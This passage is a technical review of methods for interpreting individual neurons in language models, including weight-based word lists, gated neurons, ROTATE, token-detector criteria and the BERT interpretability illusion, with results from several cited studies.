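The best word in the vocabulary reached only about 3% of a neuron's potential activation. The optimised inputs were 1.29 times as long as word embeddings, which is far too little to explain activations 33 times as high. Their cosine similarity with the nearest word was 0.124, no higher than the 0.15 expected from random vectors.

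For 99.7% of neurons, the word nearest to the neuron's weights was not the word that activated it most. For one neuron in the top layer, the three nearest words were "contradictory", "cerambycidae" (a family of beetles) and "conflicting". Their cosines were 0.19, 0.17 and 0.16, barely above chance, so even the two related words are weak evidence that this neuron detects contradiction.

From these results, Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT do not encode words. The 3% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A neuron with an activation of 1.28 on one word and 0 on every other would be a perfect keyword detector for any text BERT processes, even if some artificial mixture could raise its activation to 42.5. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that their optimised inputs may be adversarial, meaning that they exploit parts of the input space that no real text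 occupies. Unrestricted searches of this kind are known to produce such inputs in image models.

Baeumel and colleagues checked that the method can find a word when there is one to find. For each of 100 words, they took the neurons that the word activates most, relative to each neuron's maximum for any word, and optimised one input for the whole group. The word itself was the nearest to the optimised input in 67% of cases with 250 neurons, but in none with ten. The method therefore works for large groups, although they concede that choosing the neurons by the word may seem circular.

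The GPT-2 and BERT results are less contradictory than they look, because they concern neurons at different depths. The input to a neuron in GPT-2's first feed-forward layer still resembles an embedding, so the words closest to the neuron's weights are a reasonable guide to what activates it. In BERT, one or more full layers lie between the embedding and the measured activation, and the input that activates a neuron most strongly can be far from any word. Wang and colleagues' sentiment neuron is in RoBERTa, which has the same general design as BERT. If the neuron is in an upper layer, as most skill neurons are, the words with the highest cosine similarity to its weights may also be a poor guide to what activates it.

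### Words that a neuron promotes

A neuron's output weights V can also produce a word list, but this list shows which tokens the neuron promotes rather than which tokens activate it. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final state with that token's output vector. A neuron with positive activation a adds aV to the state, so it promotes the tokens whose output vectors align with V. GPT-2 uses the same token vectors for input and output, which makes it easy to mistake this list for one made from the neuron's input weights.

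A feature's input and output word lists can differ sharply. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on sentences about competition in business and finance but promotes words related to war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who mistook the output list for an input list would expect the feature to be active on text about battles.

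Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three ways of collecting evidence about a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature. The first, which is the usual one, finds the passages that activate it most. The second compares its output vector with every token in the vocabulary and takes the top and bottom 50. The third sets its activation to a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model then turned each kind of evidence into a short description.

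They then tested the descriptions in two ways. For the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron according to the description and five that should not. The description passed if the neuron's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, they raised the neuron's activation while the model wrote text, and a judge had to pick that text from three sets, two of which came from other neurons or features.

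Descriptions based on activating passages did better on the input test, and those based on output did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. For feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 85.6% of the descriptions based on passages passed the input test, compared with 71.2% of those based on output weights. A description unrelated to the neuron should pass about half the time. The words near a neuron's output weights therefore give some indication of what activates it, but example passages are considerably more informative.

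They also read the descriptions of 100 sparse autoencoder features that had passed both tests. The input and output descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, for another 23% the output description was a broader version of the input one, and for 13% they had no clear relation. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they computed RoBERTa's cosine list from output weights. If they did, "sham" and "bogus" are words the neuron suppresses when active, and the list is hardly a test of keyword detection.

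Word lists read from weights have an advantage for features that never activate on the passages researchers use to describe them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the output words of such features in Gemma-2. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the model's main state and 9% of those in its feed-forward layers. In most of the successful cases, a single token after the start marker was enough.

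### Neurons with two sets of input weights

Most recent models use gated neurons, which have two vectors of input weights. With G for the gate weights and K for the other input weights, the activation is

a = Swish(x·G) × (x·K)

where Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). This function leaves large positive values nearly unchanged and brings large negative values close to zero, but moderately negative values remain slightly negative. Llama and OLMo use this version, and Gemma uses a close relative. The activation can now be strongly positive or strongly negative, and there are four combinations of signs:

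| x·G | x·K | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.3 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.3 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.7 |
| −2 | −3 | 0.7 |

A cosine list for K alone cannot predict the activation, because the activation's sign depends on both x·K and x·G. A token at the bottom of both the K and G lists can produce a positive activation, as the last row shows. In a list of average activations, a word with an activation of 5.3 in half its occurrences and −5.3 in the other half scores 0, the same as a word to which the neuron never responds.

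In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a tool that shows example texts separately for each combination. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of text and examined a neuron in its last layer. Its output weights point towards "again", while both sets of input weights point away from it. In 67.7% of the neuron's activations, the gate was positive and x·K was negative, so the activation was negative. This is unexpected because the two sets of input weights are similar, which should usually give x·G and x·K the same sign and make the activation positive.

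The clearest pattern was in the 17.3% of cases where both were negative. In the strongest of these examples, "again" was the next word or a plausible one, such as after "once". The neuron thus reinforces "again" when the model already predicts it. These activations never exceeded 1.58, while the neuron's extremes were 3.48 and −5.12, so a ranking by activation would have missed them. The strongest positive examples had no obvious theme. One ended in "door" and another in the last part of "volcanoes".

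RoBERTa's neurons are not gated, so this problem does not affect Wang and colleagues' lists. Repeating their checks on a current model would require separate cosine lists for G and K, and separate average-activation lists for the four combinations.

### ROTATE and the words hidden in a mixture

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things has weights that mix several directions. Even if the words are read from the right weight vector, the closest ones may not be close to any of those directions. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method for separating the directions without running the model on any text.

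ROTATE relies on kurtosis, a measure of how much a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values. Take the products z of a weight vector with the output vectors of all tokens. If μ is their average and σ their standard deviation, then

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

Excess kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve. If ten tokens out of 10,000 had a product of 1 and the rest had 0, it would be about 995. A direction with high kurtosis therefore singles out a small group of tokens. To check that such directions tend to represent a single concept, Avrahamy and colleagues looked at neurons that an earlier study had linked to one concept each. The median neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

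The method starts from a neuron's weight vector n and searches for a vector v of the same length that minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v) + 1 − cos(v, n)

The first term rewards directions that single out a few tokens, and the rest penalises moving away from the neuron's actual weights, with λ setting the balance. When the search converges on a vector, ROTATE records it as a "channel", masks the tokens with the most extreme products and starts again, for 50 rounds. It also masks known under-trained tokens from the start, because their vectors have extreme lengths and the search otherwise kept converging on them.

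In a sample of 20 neurons from Gemma-2 2B, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the neuron's own ranking, so a plain list would not show them. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the 128,000 expected for random tokens. This could mean that plain lists miss most of what a neuron responds to, or that the search finds coherent groups of words that have little to do with the neuron. The second possibility is a serious concern for any method that looks for coherent lists.

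Avrahamy and colleagues therefore compared the channels with the neurons' behaviour. One language model described each channel, and another wrote some sentences that fitted the description and some that did not. The description passed if the neuron's peak activation was significantly higher on the sentences that fitted. In a separate test, a judge saw a passage that strongly activated the neuron and had to choose the matching channel's description from five.

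| Source of the descriptions | Passed the sentence test | Matched to the right passage |
|---|---|---|
| ROTATE channels | 46–71% | 49–60% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 33–49% | 36–49% |
| Neuron's top tokens, in blocks of 50 | 10% | 4% |
| Random baseline | 17–25% | 20% |

The ranges for ROTATE and the autoencoders cover two layers each in Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The figures for the neuron's own top tokens are the closest available test of a plain list from raw weights. They come from only 20 Gemma neurons, but they are very poor. A score of 4%, where guessing gives 20%, probably means that the judge avoided these descriptions because they were so incoherent.

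The channels did much better, so they are not just an artefact of the search, but about half of the descriptions in Gemma failed the sentence test. Four runs from different random starting points found nearly the same channels, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matching ones. This shows that the result is stable, but not that it is complete. Avrahamy and colleagues also combined the channels into descriptions of whole Llama neurons. On moderately activating passages, a judge preferred these to the best descriptions from activating text in 63% to 69% of comparisons. On the most activating passages, ROTATE was nearly tied with a method that used both text and top tokens.

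One neuron in Gemma-2 2B has a strongly negative activation on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817" and a positive one on technical text about negation or plus and minus signs. One of its channels has "negative" and "positive" as its top tokens, so opposites can share a direction. The channel represents the topic of polarity without favouring either side. A similar list for a sentiment neuron would show that the neuron responds to talk of good and bad, but not whether it tells them apart.

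ROTATE can find only directions that line up with the vocabulary. Avrahamy and colleagues give neurons that track position in the text as an example of what it misses. It may also miss a contextual sentiment neuron, if earlier layers store a passage's overall sentiment in a direction that no token's vector shares.

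## Neurons that do detect single words in OPT and GPT-2

Some neurons in language models are keyword detectors. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted thousands of them in OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Their test requires more evidence than a word list provides.

### The criterion for a token detector

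OPT's activation function turns every negative number into exactly zero, so a neuron is either active or inactive at each position. Voita and colleagues ran more than 5 million tokens from Wikipedia, Reddit, computer code and other sources through the models and recorded where each neuron was active. They concentrated on the lower half of each model and applied three steps:

1. At most five tokens account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.
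2. Of these tokens, keep only those on which the neuron is active at least 95% of the time.
3. The tokens that remain still account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.

They left out the marker that begins each text, because it accounts for most of the activations of many neurons.

Four invented neurons show what each step does. Suppose "terrible" occurs 400 times in the corpus.

| Neuron | Active on "terrible" | Active on other tokens | Result |
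|---|---|---|---|
| A | 396 of 400 times | 10 times, on ten different words | passes: active on 99% of occurrences, which are 97.5% of its activations |
| B | 200 of 400 times | 5 times, on five different words | fails step 2: active on only half the occurrences |
| C | 400 of 400 times | 600 times, on hundreds of words | fails step 1: no five tokens come close to 95% |
| D | 400 of 400 times | 100 times, all on "plot", which occurs 2,000 times | fails step 3: without "plot", only 80% of its activations remain |

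"Terrible" would probably top the average-activation list for all four neurons, but only neuron A is a token detector. The list is informative about step 2, since a token's average is high if the neuron is usually active on it. It does not show how many of the neuron's activations are on other tokens.

The criterion is also strict in that a neuron active only on twenty words of praise would fail step 1, although most people would call it a keyword detector. Voita and colleagues' counts are therefore better read as a minimum.

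### How many there are and where they sit

The largest OPT model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million feed-forward neurons. Larger models generally have more of them. In the smaller models the number rises over the first layers and then falls, while models with 13 billion parameters or more have many from the first layer. The 350-million-parameter model is an exception, and its neurons show no comparable focus on a few tokens. Voita and colleagues suspect this is because it normalises its state after each attention and feed-forward part, unlike the other models.

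Most detectors respond to several forms of one word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title", or "he", "him" and "himself". In the largest model, the detectors in any one layer cover at most 1,500 tokens, but those in all layers together cover over 10,000, because different layers mostly detect different words.

Unexpectedly, more than 80% of the token detectors have output weights that point away from the tokens that activate them. For example, one neuron that is active on "weather" suppresses "weather" and promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow that word. A cosine list made from such a neuron's output weights would tend to have the neuron's keywords at the bottom.

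If Wang and colleagues used output weights for RoBERTa's sentiment neuron, "sham" and "bogus", which are at the bottom of its cosine list, could therefore activate it. This is uncertain because the pattern comes from the lower half of a different kind of model, and most skill neurons are in RoBERTa's upper layers.

Voita and colleagues also looked for neurons that respond to fixed sequences of three tokens, allowing up to 50 sequences per neuron. Larger models again had more of these neurons, and the number of sequences with a detector jumped at 30 billion parameters. A neuron that responded only to "waste of time" would fail the single-token test, because "time" usually occurs in other phrases. It would still depend on exact wording, so failing the test does not show that a neuron responds to more than a fixed phrase.

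### Unigram neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found word detectors while testing whether models that differ only in their random starting weights learn the same neurons. They compared five versions of GPT-2 medium on 100 million tokens and looked for neurons whose activations closely matched those of a neuron in each of the other versions. Of the 98,304 neurons in one version, 1,253 passed their threshold.

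After inspecting many of these by hand, they wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test gives every position in the text a label y, which is 1 if the position has some property and 0 if it does not. The property might be that the token is "on", contains a digit or is a plural noun. If β is the share of positions with label 1, the test's score is

1 − [(1 − β) × (variance of a where y = 0) + β × (variance of a where y = 1)] / (variance of a)

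where a is the neuron's activation. The score is 1 if the label determines the activation completely and 0 if knowing the label does not help.

The most common type was the unigram neuron, which responds to one word or word piece and is inactive on nearly everything else. Most were in the first two layers, and there were often several near duplicates for the same word. A common word can have up to four tokens, depending on whether it is capitalized and whether a space precedes it, and two neurons for the same word could respond differently to these variants. For 18 of the 26 letters, Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that are most active on the letter alone and somewhat active on tokens that begin with it.

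They then shifted the labels by one position, so that each token had the label of the token before it. This revealed many neurons that respond to the previous token, mostly in layers 4 to 6. One is active after a comma. Its average-activation list would probably contain words like "but" and "which", so a reader might mistake it for a conjunction detector.

These counts cover only the small minority of neurons that recur across models, so they do not measure how common unigram neurons are across GPT-2. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes first-layer neurons in GPT-2 small that respond to the surrounding text, so even the first layer has other kinds of neurons.

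### The share of variance that the current token explains

Gurnee and colleagues' score extends naturally from one word to the whole vocabulary. The analyst predicts every activation by the average for the token at that position, then measures how much of the variation these predictions account for:

share explained = 1 − [sum over tokens w of (n_w/N) × (variance of a on w)] / (variance of a)

Here n_w is the number of times token w occurs and N is the number of tokens in the corpus. The calculation uses the same averages as the average-activation list but also measures how much individual activations differ from them.

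Suppose "terrible" occurs 100 times in a corpus of 100,000 tokens. One neuron has an activation of 1 on every "terrible" and 0 elsewhere. Another has an activation of 1 on only 50 of them, depending on the context, and 0 elsewhere.

| Neuron | Average on "terrible" | Variance of all activations | Variance left after using the token's average | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active on every "terrible" | 1 | 0.0010 | 0 | 1 |
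| Active on half of them | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.00025 | 0.50 |

"Terrible" is first in both lists because every other token has an average of 0. The lists would look the same, but half of the second neuron's behaviour depends on context. For a rare word, the share explained is approximately the fraction of the word's occurrences on which such a neuron is active, so if the neuron were active on a tenth of them, the share would be about 0.1.

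The measure also shows that the word lists in the opening toy example were misleading. The neuron there was active on all five words in praise and on none in criticism, but the current word explains only 17% of the variance in its activations, while a label for praise or criticism explains 84%. Part of the 17% is an accident of the corpus, in which "ending" occurred only in praise.

A neuron can have a high share without being a keyword detector. If each word were always or never a noun, a neuron active on every noun would have a share close to 1, but it would respond to thousands of words. Voita and colleagues' limit of five tokens excludes such neurons. A low share does not distinguish a bag-of-words unit from a contextual sentiment neuron, because both depend on more than the current token.

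The analyst should compute each token's average activation on one half of the corpus and the share explained on the other. If both are computed on the same text, a token that occurs once predicts its own activation perfectly. Rare words then make the share too high for the same reason that they often rank at the top of word lists, which is that their averages come from very few occurrences.

An analyst can use the calculation where the three-step criterion does not fit. RoBERTa's activations are rarely exactly zero, so there is no natural cutoff between active and inactive. For newer models with gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze recommend treating the four sign combinations separately, and an analyst could calculate a share for each.

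### Lookup tables in OpenAI's GPT-2 study

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used token averages as a baseline for neuron explanations written by GPT-4. They gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activate a neuron in GPT-2 XL and asked it for a short explanation. A second run of GPT-4, given only the explanation, predicted the neuron's activation at each token of other passages. The explanation's score was usually the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

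In *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe two baselines from the study. The first predicted a neuron's activation from a complete lookup table of its average activation for each token. For the second, GPT-4 wrote an explanation from the top entries of that table, much as a person would read a printed word list. They describe the scores as generally quite low, and lower for neurons in deeper layers.

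These correlations can make the predictions seem more accurate than they are. When the predictions are token averages from the same text, the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the neuron that is active on half the occurrences of "terrible" would have a correlation of 0.71 with its lookup table, although the table explains only half the variance. In layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, GPT-4's explanations scored an average of 0.147 on a mixture of strongly activating and random passages. Predictions with that correlation explain only about 2% of the variance, even with the best rescaling. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the model's 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, which corresponds to about 64% of the variance.

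Bills and colleagues also tested a baseline that uses a neuron's weights for each token, which is closer to a cosine list. In the data released with the study, a token's input weight is the dot product of its embedding with the neuron's input weights, after the model's learned scaling of each entry. Unlike a cosine, this dot product depends on the embedding's length. It still leaves out the context, so it could not distinguish the two "terrible" neurons either.

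These baselines may be most useful for finding neurons that they fail to predict. Bills and colleagues found many of their less obvious neurons, including neurons for similes, by comparing explanations with token baselines. "Like" would probably be near the top of a simile neuron's word list, but most uses of "like" are not similes, so a table that predicts the same activation for every "like" would do badly. A search for contextual sentiment neurons could start the same way, with neurons whose activations are predicted much better by a label for the passage's attitude than by the current token.

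Neither a correlation nor a share of variance shows whether the unexplained part of a neuron's activity affects the model's predictions. Bills and colleagues measured this with a score that takes more compute. They replaced the neuron's activations with the ones predicted from the explanation and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. They then compared this with the change from fixing the neuron at its overall average. If the predicted activations caused a quarter as much change as the fixed average, the score was 0.75. The same procedure with a lookup table in place of the explanation would show how much of a neuron's effect on the model depends on the current word alone.

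### Neuron to Graph and the need for context

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, measured how the need for context grows from layer to layer. Their model had six layers of 3,072 neurons each and an activation function that reduces how many neurons in a layer are active at once. For each neuron, they took the 20 passages that activated it most, used ten to build a predictor and tested it on the other ten. They counted a neuron as firing if its activation exceeded half its maximum.

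The simplest predictor was a lookup table that stored the highest activation seen on each token rather than the average. A second table also required the five preceding tokens to match. The third predictor, the graph, required only the context that affected the neuron's activation. To build it, Foote and colleagues started from the most activating token and added earlier tokens one at a time until the neuron reached at least half of its activation in the full passage. They then replaced each remaining context token with padding to see which ones affected the activation. Another language model suggested substitutes for those tokens, and they kept the ones that still activated the neuron.

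Precision is the share of predicted firings that are correct, and recall is the share of actual firings that the method predicts.

| Layer | Token table: precision | Recall | Five-token context: precision | Recall | Graph: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Second | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Third | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
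| Fourth | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Fifth | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Sixth | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

The token table's recall stays near 0.8 even in the last layer, so most firings happen on tokens that had already activated the neuron in the first ten passages. But its precision falls from 0.45 to 0.20 by the last layer, where four in five predicted firings are wrong because the neuron does not fire on the same words in other contexts. This resembles the neuron that responds to only some occurrences of "terrible", and a word list would hide the problem in both cases.

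The token table predicts that a neuron will fire on every occurrence of a token that has activated it strongly even once, so it scores somewhat worse than a table of average activations would. To test the role of context more directly, Foote and colleagues removed preceding tokens step by step for 100 neurons in each layer. On average, neurons in later layers needed much more context to activate fully. One neuron in the fifth layer depended on the words "category: reptiles" and on "idae", an ending of animal family names, at varying distances from the token where it fired.

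Foote and colleagues also found a neuron that responds to many apparently unrelated tokens, as long as they belong to a sequence that has already occurred in the text. A word list for this neuron would look random, and it would be correct to conclude that the neuron does not select for keywords. So a contextual neuron can produce a random-looking list, but the researchers needed a test with repeated sequences to establish what this one responds to.

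### A word's form and its sense

Even a neuron that responds to "funny" only in some contexts may be distinguishing between the senses "amusing" and "odd" rather than tracking sentiment. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) studied differences in word sense using 407 nouns and verbs with at least two clearly distinct meanings, in sentences where people had marked the sense of each word.

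They first compared the activations of whole layers for pairs of sentences. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar for the same word in different senses than for different words with the same meaning. In Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively. They then divided the difference between these two averages by the difference between the most similar kind of pair (same word, same sense) and the least similar (different word, different sense). A positive ratio means that sharing a word increases similarity more than sharing a meaning does. The ratio fell from 0.74 in GPT-2's first layer to 0.29 in its last, and from 0.66 to 0.21 in BERT, so the word's form matters less in later layers but still matters.

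For single neurons, they compared the average activations μ_A and μ_B on sentences with senses A and B of a word:

selectivity = |μ_A − μ_B| / (standard deviation within the senses)

A neuron counts as sense-selective if this value is above 2, and as sense-blind if it is below 0.5 and the neuron is reasonably active. Form detectors, identified separately, are neurons whose activation on a word is steady across all its sentences and clearly different on other words. In GPT-2, 67.3% of the form detectors were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective.

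Ait Hou and Hwa present this as independent support because they found the form detectors without using the sense labels. But the definition of a form detector makes sense-selective ones unlikely. A neuron whose activation is high for one sense of a word and low for the other varies a lot across the word's sentences, so it scores poorly for steadiness. This makes the 0.1% less informative than the 67.3%.

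Fewer than 1% of neurons in any layer of GPT-2 or BERT were sense-selective, and some of those may be due to chance. If activations are normally distributed, about 1.3% of neurons with no preference would exceed 2 with five sentences per sense, the study's minimum, but only about 0.03% would with ten, which is close to the study's average.

An intervention provides better evidence that the distinction is real. For 53 words, Ait Hou and Hwa fixed 142 neurons selective for one sense at their average activations and measured GPT-2's perplexity, which rises when the model predicts text worse. Fixing the neurons for sense B raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on the others. Fixing the same number of sense-blind neurons changed perplexity by less than 0.2 on either set of sentences.

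Small differences in many sense-blind neurons can still add up to distinguish a word's senses, even if none of the neurons would look contextual on its own. In a separate test on 20 ambiguous words, a classifier that used many of these neurons identified the sense 83.6% of the time, compared with 89.8% for one that used the most selective quarter of neurons.

A unit can also ignore a word's sense without being a word detector. Ait Hou and Hwa describe a sparse autoencoder feature in GPT-2 that responds equally to both senses of 232 words, including "church", "kick" and "cell", and conclude that it encodes word form. But the feature is active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it cannot identify any of these words and would fail the first step of Voita and colleagues' test by a wide margin.

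Even if a neuron distinguished between senses of a word, that would not show that it tracks sentiment in context. "Funny" means amusing in both "a funny film" and "not a funny film", so a neuron that detects this sense should respond equally to both, unlike a contextual sentiment neuron.

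## BERT neurons whose meaning changes with the dataset

The texts that activate a neuron most can share a clear theme in one corpus and an unrelated theme in another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed this in BERT by ranking whole sentences by activation. Average-activation lists also rank text from a corpus, so they have the same weakness.

### The same neuron on four datasets

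The sentences came from four datasets: Quora questions, the question-answering task QNLI, Wikipedia and a large collection of novels. For each sentence, Bolukbasi and colleagues took BERT's final-layer state at the marker that opens the text. A "neuron" in their study is one coordinate of that state, not a hidden unit of a feed-forward layer.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" describes an experiment in which people looked at the sentences from one dataset that most activated a neuron and named any pattern they saw. They then did the same with the other datasets. For neuron 221, the top sentences from one dataset suggested that it encodes song titles, while those from another had a theme unrelated to songs. Someone who had used only the first dataset would have reported a song-title neuron and had convincing examples of it.

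A linear combination of activations is a weighted sum of several coordinates and corresponds to a direction in the space of BERT's states. Like a single neuron, it can seem to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex, so a clear theme is weak evidence that a neuron has a special function.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem with sparse autoencoder features. Automatic descriptions of these features got similar scores whether the transformer was trained or had random weights.

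### Why a direction can seem to have a theme

Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main explanations. The first is that each dataset covers only a narrow part of the sentences people could write, and so occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. Write a sentence's state as μ + δ, where μ is the average state of its dataset and δ is the sentence's difference from that average. Its activation along a direction v is

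v·μ + v·δ

The first term is the same for every sentence in the dataset, so the ranking depends only on how the sentences differ from each other. Along the same direction v, Quora questions might differ mostly in whether they are about money, while sentences from novels might differ mostly in whether someone is speaking. The top sentences from the two datasets would then have different themes.

The other explanation is that sentences with similar states tend to be similar in meaning. If the top sentences for a direction lie close together, they will probably share a theme whatever the direction is.

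Sentences can activate strongly along one direction without being close together. For a rough estimate, suppose the differences δ are normally distributed with equal spread in 768 dimensions, and the top sentences are all four standard deviations out along v. The cosine between two of these differences is then only about 16/783, or 0.02. With 20 dimensions, it is about 16/35, or 0.46. The second explanation therefore works only if BERT's sentences vary mainly along a few dimensions or form clusters.

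Some directions in BERT's representation space track the same concept across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe these as global directions, along which the concept becomes stronger in every part of the space. A global sentiment direction would rank praise above criticism in film reviews, news and novels. Other directions track a concept only within one dataset or a small region of the space, so a good result on film reviews alone cannot show whether a sentiment neuron is global.

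*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a later paper on a different illusion, attributes the BERT result to "subtle polysemanticity", meaning that a neuron responds to several unrelated things. On this account, neuron 221 responds to both song titles and something else, and each dataset contains good examples of only one. This is compatible with the geometric explanation, since a random direction would also respond to a mixture of things.

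### Whether feed-forward neurons have the same problem

Weighted sums of coordinates may show the same effect as single neurons partly because the neurons in the study are themselves coordinates of the transformer's state. According to Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, nothing in the mathematics of the transformer makes a single coordinate more meaningful than a random direction. Anthropic's researchers found that coordinates are special in practice, and they tentatively attribute this to the optimizer used in training. There is more reason to expect a hidden unit of a feed-forward layer to be special, because the activation function applies to each unit separately.

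An experiment with an image transformer supports this distinction. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, predicted activations in ViT-B/16 from short descriptions. In the last block, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.35 with feed-forward neurons' activations but only 0.15 with the state's coordinates. Wang and colleagues' sentiment neuron in RoBERTa is a feed-forward neuron, so its top examples may be more trustworthy than those in the BERT study, although they can still only come from the chosen corpus.

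*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its own work may avoid the illusion. The researchers studied neurons that promote a particular next token, which they expect to behave more consistently than other neurons. They also checked that each set of top prompts came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixture of text datasets. They concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum only in one kind of text. Requiring two parts of the Pile is a weak test, but a theme that appears in both is less likely to come from one dataset's peculiarities.

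### Film-review words and news words

An average-activation list depends on the corpus because a word's average mixes all the contexts in which the word occurs:

mean activation of w = sum over contexts c of (share of w's occurrences in c) × (mean activation on w in c)

The order of the list depends on both the neuron's activation in each context and how often each context occurs in the corpus. Changing the corpus can therefore reorder the list without any change in the neuron.

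Suppose a contextual sentiment neuron has an activation of 2 at every word of a passage that praises something and 0 everywhere else. An analyst computes its average activation for each of five words in film reviews and in news.

| Word | Reviews: occurrences in praise | Reviews: mean | News: occurrences in praise | News: mean | Both corpora together: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moving | 90 of 100 | 1.8 | 10 of 100 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
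| performance | 280 of 400 | 1.4 | 40 of 100 | 0.8 | 1.28 |
| film | 500 of 1,000 | 1.0 | 15 of 50 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| volunteers | 3 of 10 | 0.6 | 160 of 200 | 1.6 | 1.55 |
| rescued | 5 of 20 | 0.5 | 70 of 100 | 1.4 | 1.25 |

The review list starts with "moving" and "performance", which suggests a neuron for good acting. The news list starts with "volunteers" and "rescued", which suggests one for rescue work. Merging the corpora doesn't help much, so it is better to keep the lists separate. "Volunteers" comes first in the merged list mainly because nearly all its occurrences are in the news, where it mostly appears in praise.

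Separate lists can also be used to test for keyword detection. A strict keyword detector has the same activation on "moving" wherever the word occurs, so its average should be the same in both corpora. The invented neuron's average drops from 1.8 to 0.2, so it is not a strict keyword detector. The test does not distinguish a contextual sentiment neuron from a bag-of-words unit. A change in word sense could also explain part of the drop, since "moving" often means "touching" in reviews and "changing place" in news.

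Wang and colleagues do not name the corpus used for RoBERTa's average-activation lists. The words at the bottom of the SST-2 list, such as "official", "repression", "illegal" and "regime", look more like news than film reviews. The averages may come from general text, though without the corpus's name this is only a guess. If they do, the list shows how the neuron responds to text quite unlike the reviews it classifies so well.

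In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) measured how much accuracy word lists lose on a new corpus. They trained sparse autoencoders on vectors that represent whole medical texts. For each feature, they listed the words that were unusually frequent in the five passages and five search queries that activated it most. A language model then used the list to estimate whether the feature would be active on other texts. The correlation between these estimates and the feature's actual activity was 0.44 on new texts from the original corpus and between 0.24 and 0.31 on five other medical corpora.

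The word lists were still useful, but much less so, even though all six corpora were about medicine or biology. Descriptions written by a language model did about as well as the lists, with a correlation of 0.44 on the original corpus and 0.23 to 0.33 on the others, so turning the words into a sentence barely reduced the dependence on the corpus.

### The "race" neuron

A corpus may also contain too few examples of something a neuron responds to. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, rebuilt the image-caption network that Kádár and colleagues had studied, which has separate pathways for pictures and words. One of their neurons was the output unit for "race" in the word pathway, whose activation is the model's score for "race" as the next word.

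They first searched the captions for the five-word phrase that activated this unit most. It was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45, so the unit seemed to be about horse racing. They then constructed a phrase, starting with a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary at each of the five positions and adjusting the mixtures to raise the activation. They added random noise and gradually forced each mixture towards a single word.

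The result was "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", with an activation of 13.32. (The misspelling comes from the model's dictionary.) Poerner and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to both horse and motorbike racing. But the phrase contains words for both, and the paper gives no activation for motorbike words alone, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

Their method beat corpus search by a wide margin across 160 randomly chosen units in each pathway. It also showed that some words in the top captions appeared only because captions are grammatical. For one unit in the picture pathway, the best phrase in the corpus, "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", had an activation of 48.44, while the constructed phrase, which contained no "a" or "and", reached 64.46. The picture pathway seems to ignore such words, although they are common in the captions that activate it.

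Constructed inputs can mislead too. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an image-model neuron that responds to random noise, but whose "optimal" image may be a plain grey square. The words closest to BERT's optimised inputs were also a poor guide to its neurons. Poerner and colleagues avoided part of this problem by requiring real words, but their phrases are still unlike anything a person would write.

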